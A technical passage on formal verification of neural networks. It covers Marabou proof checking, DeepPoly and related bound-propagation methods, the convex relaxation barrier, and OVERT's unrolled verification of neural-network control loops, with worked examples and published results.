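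Isac and colleagues tried this on 180 queries about the aircraft networks. Marabou reported no solution for 113 of them, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected 77 leaves from 16 queries. Isac and colleagues passed each rejected leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed in under 20 seconds that the case had no solution. Rounding had therefore invalidated some of the proofs, but all 113 answers were correct. General-purpose solvers, which do very badly on whole networks, can thus easily handle the small cases at the leaves of the tree.

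Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than solving the queries. The full overhead is higher, because Isac and colleagues measured it against a weakened Marabou, with the bound-tightening components that did not yet support proof production switched off. Marabou 2.0 still supports proof production with only some of its features, which do not include parallel solving. The 2022 proofs also start after Marabou's initial simplification of the query, so the checker would not catch an error in that stage.

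The size of the proofs is a more basic limit. A counterexample is a short list of numbers, but a proof that none exists has a leaf for every case the solver had to refute, and there can be exponentially many. Because the problem is NP-complete, a method that always gave short proofs would prove that NP equals coNP. Whether they are equal is an open question in complexity theory, but most researchers expect that they are not, and so that no such method exists. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces the size of the proofs that solvers produce.

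The checker itself might contain a mistake. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses this with a checker written in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The soundness theorem guarantees that if the checker accepts a proof, the original query has no solution. This guarantee applies to the network as a function on real numbers and does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

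Proofs can also speed up the search that produces them. The weights at a leaf identify the constraints behind the contradiction. If a split contributed nothing, the contradiction would have arisen without it. Suppose that Example A's two ReLUs were part of a network with hundreds of others, and that the solver had split on thirty of those before it refuted the case in which Example A's two are both active. The refutation uses only E1 to E5 and the bounds on x1 and y. The solver can therefore record that these two ReLUs are never both active in a counterexample, and skip that combination in every other branch. Much of the power of solvers for logical formulas comes from recording such conflicts, and Isac and colleagues proposed in 2022 to derive them from the weights. *PICID* (2025) develops this proof-driven learning for neural networks. It extends the conflict analysis in Reluplex, which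 used each contradiction only once, to decide how far to go back, by keeping recorded conflicts in force for the rest of the search.

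## Bounding the outputs by abstract interpretation: DeepPoly

Reluplex may have to refute thousands of cases to prove a single property. DeepPoly instead computes bounds that hold for all the inputs at once, and its running time depends mainly on the size of the network.

The method uses abstract interpretation, a general theory of approximating what programs do, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. Industry used the theory long before Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) brought it to neural networks in *AI2*. Urban and Miné describe how aircraft makers check flight software with Astrée, a tool that looks for arithmetic errors and invalid memory accesses in programs of up to a few million lines and raises very few false alarms.

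### Shapes and rules

The designer of an analysis first chooses an abstract domain, the family of shapes in which the analysis represents sets of values. Each type of layer then needs a rule, called an abstract transformer. The rule takes a shape that contains everything that could enter the layer and returns a shape that contains everything that could leave it. If γ(a) is the set of points in a shape a, a rule f# for a layer f is sound when, for every shape a,

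f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

The returned shape must contain every true output, though it may also contain extra points. If every rule is sound, so is the whole chain, because each layer starts from a shape that contains all its true inputs. The verifier then checks the property on the final shape.

Abstract interpretation needs a technique called widening to handle the loops in ordinary programs. Widening jumps to a shape large enough to cover any number of repetitions. A feed-forward network has no loops, so its analysis can stop at the last layer.

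The choice of abstract domain determines how much precision the analysis loses. More complex shapes fit the true set more closely but take more computation, and no single domain is best for every network. The static analyzer Astrée combines more than 40 domains.

### Boxes and zonotopes

A box gives each neuron only a lowest and a highest value. For Example A, this is the forward interval arithmetic that gave y ≤ 4. For y to reach 4, h1 and h2 would both have to be 2. But h1 is 2 only at the input (1, 1) and h2 is 2 only at (1, −1), and a box cannot represent that these inputs are different.

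A zonotope keeps some of this information by writing every neuron in terms of shared unknowns. Each value has the form

c0 + c1·ε1 + c2·ε2 + …,

where every ε can be anything from −1 to 1. If two neurons contain the same ε, they rise and fall together. For Example A, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so the inputs of the two ReLUs are b1 = ε1 + ε2 and b2 = ε1 − ε2, with no loss at all.

A ReLU bends the shape, and a zonotope cannot bend. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, designed a rule for this in a tool called DeepZ. It encloses an unstable ReLU in a strip between two parallel lines and adds a new ε for the position within the strip. When the input z lies between −2 and 2, the lines are 0.5z and 0.5z + 1. This gives

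h1 = 0.5·b1 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε3, h2 = 0.5·b2 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε4.

In the sum, the two ε2 terms cancel, and y = 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is better than the box's because the zonotope records that x2 pushes the two ReLUs in opposite directions. The lower bound is worse because the strip allows a ReLU to have a negative output. AI2 also used zonotopes, but with general-purpose rules that did not use the structure of a ReLU, and it was slower and less precise than DeepZ.

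General polyhedra are among the most computationally demanding abstract domains. They allow any number of linear inequalities between any neurons. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially, and the analysis becomes infeasible with thousands of neurons.

### Two lines and two numbers for each neuron

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, looked for something between zonotopes and general polyhedra. Their domain, DeepPoly, treats a unit's weighted sum and its activation as two separate neurons. For each neuron it stores:

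- a linear expression in earlier neurons that the neuron's value never falls below
- a linear expression in earlier neurons that the value never exceeds
- a number l that the value never falls below
- a number u that the value never exceeds

For a weighted sum, both linear expressions are simply the sum itself, so a linear layer loses nothing. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, there are three cases:

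- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active throughout, and both expressions are z.
- If u ≤ 0, it is inactive throughout, and both expressions are 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable. The upper expression is u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower expression is either 0 or z.

In the third case both 0 and z are valid lower bounds, and using both would give a tighter, triangular shape. DeepPoly allows only one because the number of combined bounds would otherwise grow exponentially. In Example A, two lower bounds for each ReLU would give four for y: 0, b1, b2 and b1 + b2. A sum of p such ReLUs would have 2^p lower bounds.

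Of the two possible lower lines, DeepPoly picks the one that encloses the smaller area with the upper line. The area is u(u − l)/2 with the lower line at 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with the lower line at z, so DeepPoly uses 0 when u ≤ −l and z otherwise. A zonotope's strip has area −l·u, which is larger than DeepPoly's area except when u = −l, where the two are equal.

When DeepPoly chooses z as the lower line, it records l as the output's lower bound, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. It does this because the later rules require the interval from l to u to contain every value that the two lines allow, and the line z allows negative values.

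Choosing the lower line that gives the smallest area is only a rule of thumb, because the best line depends on the property. In Example A the two areas are equal. The line 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact, while the line z would give y ≥ b1 + b2 = 2·x1, which guarantees only y ≥ −2. If the property were y ≥ 2·x1, however, the line z would prove it, while the line 0 would only show that y − 2·x1 ≥ −2. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) cite earlier findings that always taking the tightest-looking bounds can be less precise than fitting them to the property. Later tools optimise the slope.

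### Back-substitution

The numeric bounds l and u on a weighted sum determine which case applies to the ReLU that follows, so they need to be tight. DeepPoly computes them by back-substitution. It starts with the linear expression for the sum, replaces each neuron with that neuron's linear bound, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, it replaces a neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper expression and one with a negative coefficient by its lower expression. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

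In Example A, both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so their upper lines are 0.5·b1 + 1 and 0.5·b2 + 1, the same as in the mixed-integer relaxation with M = 2. Back-substitution combines them step by step:

y = h1 + h2
≤ (0.5·b1 + 1) + (0.5·b2 + 1)
= 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2
= x1 + 2
≤ 3.

If DeepPoly stopped after the first line and substituted the bounds h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2, it would get an upper bound of 4, the same as the box. It gets a tighter bound because it substitutes numbers only after the x2 terms have cancelled.

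| Shape | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | 4 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 3 |
| DeepPoly | 0 | 3 |
| True range | 0 | 2 |

DeepPoly therefore proves y ≤ 3.5, which a box abstraction cannot prove. It does not prove y ≤ 2.5, although Reluplex does.

Singh and colleagues' own example starts with the same small network and adds another layer to show how to compare two outputs. Let d = h1 − h2, and let the new outputs be p = ReLU(y) + ReLU(d) + 1 and q = ReLU(d). The property is that p is always larger than q, as when a classifier must always score one label above another. DeepPoly bounds p between 1 and 5.5 and q between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove the property. But if we add a neuron for the difference p − q and back-substitute, ReLU(d) cancels and the difference lies between 1 and 4, which proves the property. For a classifier with ten labels, DeepPoly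 bounds nine such differences.

Back-substitution is also the slowest step. In a network of L layers with at most n neurons each, the procedure may replace n neurons at each layer with expressions of up to n terms. Bounding a single neuron therefore takes on the order of n²·L operations, and bounding the whole network takes up to n³·L². The user can save time by stopping the substitution a few layers back and inserting the numbers there, but the bounds will be looser. The neurons within a layer do not depend on each other, so a program can process them in parallel. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* presents GPUPoly, a version for graphics processors that is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks.

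### Sigmoid, tanh and other units

The sigmoid and tanh functions curve upwards below zero and downwards above it. DeepPoly encloses them between two lines as well. The lower line passes through the curve's left end, (l, g(l)), and the upper line through its right end, (u, g(u)). If the whole range lies above zero, the lower line is the straight line joining the curve's ends, because the curve lies above it. If the whole range lies below zero, the same straight line is the upper bound. DeepPoly gives every other line the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends, which is safe because the curve is nowhere flatter than that within the range.

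For a sigmoid with inputs between −1 and 1, the values at the ends are about 0.269 and 0.731, and the slope at both ends is about 0.197. The two bounding lines are therefore parallel and about 0.07 apart, whereas a box would allow any output in a range 0.46 wide.

Max pooling layers, used in image networks, output the largest value in each group of inputs. If one input is certain to be the largest, DeepPoly sets the output equal to that input. Otherwise, it uses the input with the highest lower bound l as the lower expression, and the highest u in the group as the upper bound.

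Recurrent networks for speech contain products such as sigmoid(x)·tanh(y), which are harder to bound because no formula gives the best plane. Ryou and colleagues sample points on the surface, fit a plane below them by linear programming, and then lower the plane by the largest amount it rises above the surface anywhere. This shift makes the bound sound, since the fitted plane could otherwise cut through the surface between samples.

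### CROWN

CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), is nearly the same method as DeepPoly, but it came from a different community and started from optimisation rather than the theory of programs. Its stated aim was to find a distance around an input within which no change can alter the label. It too gives each neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound, which adapt to the neuron's range. It covers ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan, and also allows quadratic bounds instead of linear ones.

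*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that these methods fit into a single scheme. DeepPoly and CROWN both bound each neuron with an upper and a lower line, whose slopes can differ, and substitute backwards. DeepZ and an earlier tool, Fast-Lin, require the two slopes to be equal, which makes Fast-Lin a special case of CROWN. On fully connected ReLU networks, DeepZ and Fast-Lin prove the same properties, although DeepZ came from program analysis and Fast-Lin from linear approximation.

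All four methods use the same upper line for an unstable ReLU. In Example A, y is a sum of the two ReLUs with positive weights, so its upper bound depends only on the upper lines, and they all give 3.

### The convex relaxation barrier

It would be natural to blame the 3 on DeepPoly's decision to keep only one lower line. But the tightest convex relaxation of each ReLU, the full triangle, gives 3 as well. With the triangle, the constraints on the first ReLU are

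h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ b1, h1 ≤ 0.5·b1 + 1,

and those on the second have the same form. Now take the input (1, 0), where b1 and b2 are both 1, and set h1 = h2 = 1.5. Every constraint holds, since 1.5 is above 0, above 1 and equal to 0.5 + 1. So y = 3 is possible under the relaxation, while the real network outputs 2 at that input. No exact linear programming solver can improve on this, because the point satisfies everything that the solver knows about the network.

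For a single ReLU, an input of 1 with an output of 1.5 is a weighted average of two real behaviours, with weight 3/4 on input 2 with output 2 and weight 1/4 on input −2 with output 0. Any convex set that contains both behaviours must also contain this average. However, the two ReLUs of Example A cannot both have this average at once. If b1 and b2 each equalled 2 with weight 3/4, they would both equal 2 with weight at least 1/2, which would require x1 = 2, outside the input set. The relaxation still allows this combination because it treats each ReLU separately.

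Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. A method that replaces each activation separately with a convex set can do no better than the bound it gets when every set is as small as convexity permits. Many verifiers work on the dual problem, which penalizes violations of each constraint in proportion to a multiplier and gives a valid bound for any choice of multipliers. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activations, taking the dual of the original network without relaxing it first does not improve the bound, because the best multipliers give exactly the same bound as the tightest separate relaxation.

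The barrier matters little if the tightest relaxation gives results close to the truth. To test this, they solved that relaxation exactly for many networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using more than 22 years of processor time. They then compared the size of change that the relaxation proved harmless with the size at which an attack changed the label. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the network's gradient towards a wrong answer. With faster verification methods, the attack needed changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as those proven harmless. The tightest relaxation narrowed this gap only slightly.

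A weak attack could explain some of this gap, but much of it comes from the relaxation. Salman and colleagues also counted the images on which an attack could succeed, in some cases with an exact mixed-integer solver, and the tightest relaxation was still far too pessimistic. Faster or more careful versions of the same relaxation will therefore not remove that part of the gap.

The barrier does not apply to methods that relax several neurons together or split cases, nor to some methods that relax one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU as a function of all the inputs to its weighted sum, not just of the sum. In Example A, x1 is at most 1, so x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2, and 0 is also at most 1 + x2. Hence h1 ≤ 1 + x2. Similarly, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the exact answer. A neuron with many inputs has an enormous number of such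 inequalities, so the method needs a routine to pick out useful ones. On a standard collection of image networks, the resulting fast algorithm proved more than the strongest possible method to which the barrier applies.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, get past it in a different way, by making use of a failed proof. When DeepPoly is inconclusive, they add the negated property to its constraints and ask a linear programming solver how far each input and each unstable ReLU can still range. Then they run DeepPoly again with the narrower ranges. For Example A, they would add y ≥ 2.5. Since DeepPoly showed that y ≤ x1 + 2, any counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.5. Both b1 and b2 must then be at least −0.5, and the upper line for each ReLU drops from 0.5z + 1 to 0.8z + 0.4. The second run gives

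y ≤ 0.8(b1 + b2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

A counterexample would need an output of at least 2.5, so none exists. One repetition is therefore enough to prove the property that DeepPoly did not prove. The reasoning resembles the bound tightening in Reluplex. The method is still incomplete, and Yang and colleagues stop after a fixed number of rounds.

### What DeepPoly proved in 2019

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, leaving out those that the network misclassified. The property was local robustness, with ε as the largest change allowed to each pixel. The fully connected networks gave these results:

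| Data and activation | Hidden units | ε | Proven by DeepZ | Proven by DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, ReLU | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

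DeepPoly was also faster than DeepZ on these networks, up to seven times faster on the smallest CIFAR-10 network. On the sigmoid and tanh networks, it averaged at most 15 seconds, compared with at most 35 for DeepZ. It also left fewer ReLUs unstable than DeepZ on the two MNIST networks for which Singh and colleagues counted them. This partly explains its precision, since both methods lose precision on a ReLU network only at unstable ReLUs.

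The perturbations are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The percentages include only images that were proved robust, so some of the remaining images may be robust too.

The largest networks had a convolutional design, meant for images, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. Singh and colleagues used versions trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks easy to verify.

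| Data | Hidden units | ε | Proven by DeepZ | Proven by DeepPoly | Seconds, DeepZ | Seconds, DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 | 50 |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 | 61 |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 | 88 |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 | 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 | 322 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 | 331 |

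Here DeepPoly was three to ten times slower than DeepZ, because zonotopes take better advantage of the many missing connections in a convolutional layer. At the smaller perturbations, DeepPoly verified barely more properties than DeepZ, and in one row of the results slightly fewer, so approximating each ReLU with a smaller area does not guarantee a better result for the whole network.

These networks have up to 295 times as many units as the aircraft networks on which Reluplex took hours. But the comparison overstates DeepPoly's advantage, because a small neighbourhood of one image leaves many ReLUs stable, whereas the aircraft queries covered wide ranges of distance and angle. Training for verifiability makes the task easier still. On a smaller convolutional network, both tools proved more after such training than after ordinary training.

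In one experiment, Singh and colleagues tested whether DeepPoly could prove robustness to rotation. They took an image of the digit 3, allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.001, and then allowed a rotation by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single box around all the resulting images included so many impossible images that the proof failed, even when they computed the box very precisely. They then divided the range of angles into 220 half-degree pieces and computed a tight box for each from 300 smaller steps. DeepPoly proved robustness on all 220 pieces in five and a half minutes, plus two and a half minutes to compute the boxes. They reported this as the first proof of robustness to such rotations, though it covers one image and a network of 610 units.

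### Rounding

Like the steps of Reluplex, DeepPoly's rules are sound only for exact arithmetic. Singh and colleagues make the program sound in floating point by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by storing each coefficient as a small interval instead of a single number. For example, if l = −2 and u = 1, the upper line has slope 1/3, which floating point cannot represent exactly, so DeepPoly stores the nearest floating-point numbers below and above it.

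During back-substitution, the sign of a coefficient decides whether DeepPoly inserts an upper or a lower line. If rounding leaves zero inside the coefficient's interval, the sign is unknown, and DeepPoly inserts the neuron's numerical bounds instead. For sigmoid and tanh with narrow input ranges, rounding often tilts a line so that it cuts through the curve, and DeepPoly then falls back to a box. Both fallbacks loosen the bounds but keep them sound. Fast-Lin has no comparable protection against rounding errors.

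### Mistakes in the rules

An error in a rule is more serious, because it can make the tool declare false properties proven on every network that uses the rule. Marabou writes proof trees for an independent checker, but approximation-based tools return no such proofs. Their users rely on a general argument that each rule is sound, usually written by hand by experts. Urban and Miné warn that this leaves room for errors in the proofs and bugs in the programs. The DeepPoly paper's proof for sigmoid and tanh contains one such error. It reverses the condition on the second derivative, which would make the curve bend downwards below zero, but the error is harmless because the argument that follows uses the right shape.

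Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, check the rules automatically. The designer writes them in a small language, ConstraintFlow, in which DeepPoly takes about 20 lines, and the ProveSound procedure turns the soundness of each rule into a query for an SMT solver. For the upper line of a ReLU, the solver looks for numbers l < 0 < u and an input z between them for which ReLU(z) lies above the line. If there are none, the rule is sound. If a designer left out the constant term and wrote uz/(u − l), the line would be too low. With l = −2, u = 2 and z = 2, for example, it gives 1 while the ReLU gives 2, and the solver would return such numbers as a counterexample. Here a constraint-satisfaction method checks an approximation-based one, once for each rule instead of once for each network.

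Proving a rule sound is difficult because it must be sound for every possible network, of any size. ProveSound therefore uses a symbolic network, a small piece of network whose weights and values are all unknowns, to represent any part of a real network that the rule could involve. Back-substitution needs an extra step because it can pass through any number of layers. The designer states a condition that should hold throughout, for example that the expression never exceeds the neuron it bounds from below. If a single replacement always preserves this condition, it will still hold after any number of replacements.

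Singh, Sarita and colleagues print a slightly simplified version of DeepPoly that always uses 0 as the lower line of an unstable ReLU. ConstraintFlow's rules are about real numbers, so proving them correct does not remove the need for the outward rounding.

ProveSound checks the mathematics of a rule, but not the program that applies it to a network. The rules describe one neuron at a time, while fast programs process whole layers as large tables of numbers, and it is easy to make mistakes when translating one into the other. For instance, a program that multiplies a list of n numbers by an n-by-n table can match the list with the rows or with the columns. Both versions run without an error message, but only one is right. Singh, Sarita and colleagues automate this translation in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025). Their tool, Neuton, turns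 ConstraintFlow rules into code for whole layers, and they prove that the translation preserves the meaning of the rules.

They ran eight analyses on 32 networks in this way. Four were established methods, including DeepZ and DeepPoly, and the generated code was about as fast as programs hand-tuned by experts. One of the new analyses, SkipPoly, was as precise as DeepPoly on all 32 networks and at least as fast on half of them.

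## Unrolling the loop into one constraint problem

Reluplex and DeepPoly both check properties of a single pass through a network. When the network controls something, a correct result may give little information about whether the whole system is safe.

In Example B, the network's output always has the opposite sign to the state, so the control always pushes the state towards 0. A verifier could prove this sign property about the network alone. If the same network controls a more responsive plant, x' = x + 2.5u, every output still has the right sign but overshoots. Starting from 1, the state goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375.

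Conversely, the system can stay safe even when the network violates its property. Suppose the original loop has to keep the state below 2, and at x = 1 the network outputs 1 instead of −1. The state rises to 1.5, and the next correct output brings it down to 0.75.

The loop therefore needs its own proof. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) get one in *OVERT* by unrolling the loop, which means writing out every control step and giving the whole chain to a solver as one problem.

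### One copy for each step

For a horizon of T steps, the constraints are:

- x_0 is in the starting set
- u_t = f(x_t) and x_{t+1} = g(x_t, u_t), for every t from 0 to T − 1
- x_T is unsafe

Each step has its own copy of the network f and the plant g, with the same weights but new variables. The state x_1 is the output of the first copy of the plant and the input of the second copy of the network, so the shared states join the copies into a chain. The solver treats the chain as one deep network with T times as many ReLUs as a single step.

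A solution is a complete run of the system from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one, and anyone can check it by simulation. If there is no solution, no run is unsafe at step T. To prove that the system is safe at every step up to the horizon, Sidrane and colleagues pose one query per step. A requirement to reach a goal instead takes a single query that covers all the steps, because the system violates the requirement only if it is outside the goal at every step.

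### Example B over ten steps

Example B has two ReLUs per copy, so ten steps give 20 ReLUs and 2^20 = 1,048,576 activation patterns. If the state starts anywhere between −1 and 1, the property x_10 ≤ 0.001 holds, because ten halvings divide the state by 1,024, leaving at most 0.00098.

Almost none of the million patterns can occur. In each copy, one ReLU receives x and the other receives −x, so exactly one is active unless x is 0. That leaves 1,024 patterns. Halving a number never changes its sign, so every later copy has the same pattern as the first, and only two patterns remain.

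Whether a solver benefits from this depends on how it computes bounds. Take a smaller starting set, from 0.5 to 1, on which every state is positive. A solver that combines the equations finds that u_0 = −x_0 and therefore x_1 = 0.5·x_0, which is again positive. It can repeat this for all ten copies, fix all 20 ReLUs and finish without a single case split. Plain interval arithmetic puts u_0 between −1 and −0.5 and then ignores its connection to x_0:

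| State | True range | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| x_0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| x_1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.75 |
| x_2 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −0.375 to 0.75 |
| x_3 | 0.0625 to 0.125 | −0.75 to 0.9375 |

The true range halves at every step, while the computed range grows by 50%. From x_2 onwards, the computed range includes both positive and negative values, so the solver has to treat 16 of the 20 ReLUs as unstable, although none of them is.

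The original starting set, from −1 to 1, contains both positive and negative values of x_0, so no bounds can fix the ReLUs in the first copy. But one case split on the sign of x_0 is enough, because within each case the equations fix the ReLUs in the other nine copies.

Good bounds cannot always help this much. Keep the plant and the two ReLUs of Example B, but change the output weights so that

u = 2 − 6·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x).

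The loop then becomes x' = 1 − 2|x|. It maps each half of the state range, −1 to 0 and 0 to 1, onto the whole range from −1 to 1, so the next state can have either sign whatever signs the earlier states had. All 1,024 sign sequences therefore occur over ten steps, and a graph of x_10 against x_0 is a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. Every further step doubles both counts. Even perfect bounds cannot rule out any of these sequences, because they all occur.

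A solver may still not have to examine every piece. For instance, the property x_10 ≤ 1 follows from the last copy alone, since 1 − 2|x| is never above 1. But a property that depends on exactly where each run ends up may force the solver to examine a large share of the pieces.

### What makes long horizons hard

Unrolling a controller the size of one aircraft network, with 300 ReLUs, for ten steps produces a problem with 3,000 ReLUs. The number of steps depends on how much time the proof has to cover and how often the controller acts. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) points out that controllers usually perform better when they act more often, but that this makes them harder to verify because the same stretch of time contains more steps. One current benchmark, a cart that balances a pole, covers ten seconds with a control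 step every 0.02 seconds, so unrolling it would take 500 copies of the controller.

The later copies are also harder than the first. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, describes the cause as a basic difficulty of feedback, in which any looseness in the bounds on the network's outputs carries into its next inputs and compounds over time. In an unrolled query, wider bounds leave more ReLUs unstable and loosen the mixed-integer relaxation, so the solver needs more case splits.

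Linear constraints may not be able to express the plant's dynamics. A pendulum's equations contain a sine, and a car's contain its speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading.

Physical systems also move continuously, while an unrolled query has discrete steps. Example B exactly describes a plant that obeys dx/dt = u if the controller acts every half second and holds its output constant in between. If the controller acted continuously instead, the state would be multiplied by about 0.61 every half second rather than 0.5. A state that started at 1 would be at 0.0067 after five seconds, which violates the property that it is at most 0.001.

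Most plants have no exact formula for one step. Sidrane and colleagues use the Euler method, which assumes that all rates of change stay constant during a step. They stress that the resulting system is fundamentally different from the continuous one, so a proof about one does not apply to the other.

### Replacing the plant with piecewise-linear bounds

If the plant is piecewise linear, the unrolled problem is exact, and a complete solver can in principle decide it. Akintunde and colleagues, whose tool VenMAS took part in earlier rounds of the ARCH-COMP competition, encoded loops as mixed-integer problems. According to Sidrane and colleagues, work of this kind either assumes a piecewise-linear plant or replaces the plant with a model fitted to data. A fitted model may err in either direction, so a proof about the model does not carry over to the plant.

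OVERT replaces the plant with upper and lower bounds that are certain to enclose it. It starts by breaking each equation into pieces with only one nonlinear function each. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes

a = x², b = log z, c = a + y − b, d = sin c.

A product has two inputs, so OVERT rewrites x·y as exp(log x + log y), after shifting both factors so that they are positive.

OVERT then encloses each one-input function between two chains of straight line segments. Where the function curves upwards, the upper chain joins points on the curve and the lower chain consists of tangents. Where it curves downwards, the roles are reversed. OVERT places the joints to minimise the area between each chain and the curve.

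For a = x² with x between 0 and 1, the best joint for a two-piece upper chain is at x = 0.5, so the chain runs from (0, 0) through (0.5, 0.25) to (1, 1). A three-piece lower chain uses the tangents at x = 0, 0.5 and 1. At x = 0.25 the true value is 0.0625, and the bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.125. If the upper chain had only one piece, the upper bound there would be 0.25.

Such chains can be written with max and min, so they fit the same mixed-integer encoding as the ReLUs. Sidrane and colleagues first tried the Reluplex algorithm on the combined problem, but found mixed-integer solving faster and switched to Gurobi.

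The bounds above make the method incomplete, just as enclosing a sigmoid in rectangles does. For example, the solver can return x = 0.25 and a = 0.1, which the plant cannot produce. The user therefore has to simulate the real plant from the same starting state to check whether a counterexample is genuine.

Using more pieces makes spurious counterexamples rarer but adds integer variables. Sidrane and colleagues used enough pieces to keep the relative error below 2%. They found that this added little solving time, which depended much more on the variables from the network.

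OVERT also relies on approximation to set up the problem. It needs the range of x to bound sin x. That range is different at every step, so before adding each copy, OVERT computes a box that contains every state the system can reach by that step. If the box is too large, the bounds on the sine have to cover inputs that never occur.

Rounding can cause errors here too, so OVERT moves each upper chain up and each lower chain down by a small margin. When it uses Gurobi to find the smallest possible value of a state, it takes the dual bound, which is never above the true minimum, instead of the best solution Gurobi has found.

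### What OVERT proved

Sidrane and colleagues tried OVERT on four standard control problems: an inverted pendulum, a cart on a spring that a rotating weight inside it has to steady, a car that has to reach a goal, and a cruise control that has to keep its distance from the car ahead. They trained several controllers of different sizes for each of the first three. The table gives the time for direct queries about whether the system can break its requirement. It also gives the number of ReLUs times the number of steps, as a measure of the size of the last query.

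| Problem | ReLUs in the controller | Steps | ReLUs in the last query | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, small | 50 | 25 | 1,250 | proven | 77 seconds |
| Pendulum, large | 100 | 25 | 2,500 | proven | under 12 minutes |
| Cart on a spring, small | 75 | 15 | 1,125 | proven | 79 seconds |
| Cart on a spring, large | 300 | 15 | 4,500 | proven | under 9 minutes |
| Car | 100 to 300 | 10 | 1,000 to 3,000 | violated | under 15 minutes |
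| Cruise control | about 60 | 55 | about 3,300 | proven | under 15 minutes |

These problems have up to 15 times as many ReLUs as an aircraft network, and most took minutes. But the starting sets are very small. With the large cart controller, for example, each of the four state variables starts in a range 0.1 wide. Such small sets probably leave many ReLUs stable, as small neighbourhoods of an image do.

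The car's violations are due more to the short horizon than to the controllers. The horizon is ten steps of 0.2 seconds, so the car has two seconds to travel about ten units of distance from a starting speed of 1.5 units per second. Every run from the starting set misses the goal. In the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, a similar car with a different controller has ten seconds, and three tools prove that it reaches the goal.

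OVERT can also compute the range of every state variable instead of answering a single query. This takes two optimisation problems per variable, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. For the large cart controller, computing the ranges took more than 18 hours, compared with less than nine minutes for the direct queries. But a user can then compare the same ranges with any number of unsafe sets.

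When the chain becomes too long, OVERT can cut it. It computes the range of each state variable after, say, ten steps and starts a new chain from the resulting box. Each cut discards the relations between the state variables, which loosens the bounds. For the large pendulum controller, cutting after every step took less than four minutes, but the bounds were too loose to prove the property. With cuts only at steps 10 and 20, OVERT proved it in just under 12 minutes.

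Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with two other tools on the smallest pendulum and cart problems, with a 12-hour limit. dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, timed out on the pendulum and took three and a half hours on the cart. NNV, which propagates sets of states, finished the pendulum problem in about eight minutes, but its sets were too large to prove the property. On the cart it timed out, having accumulated nearly two million separate pieces by step 8. NNV handled only continuous plants at the time, so Sidrane and colleagues had to add support for discrete steps themselves, and its developers might have gotten better results.

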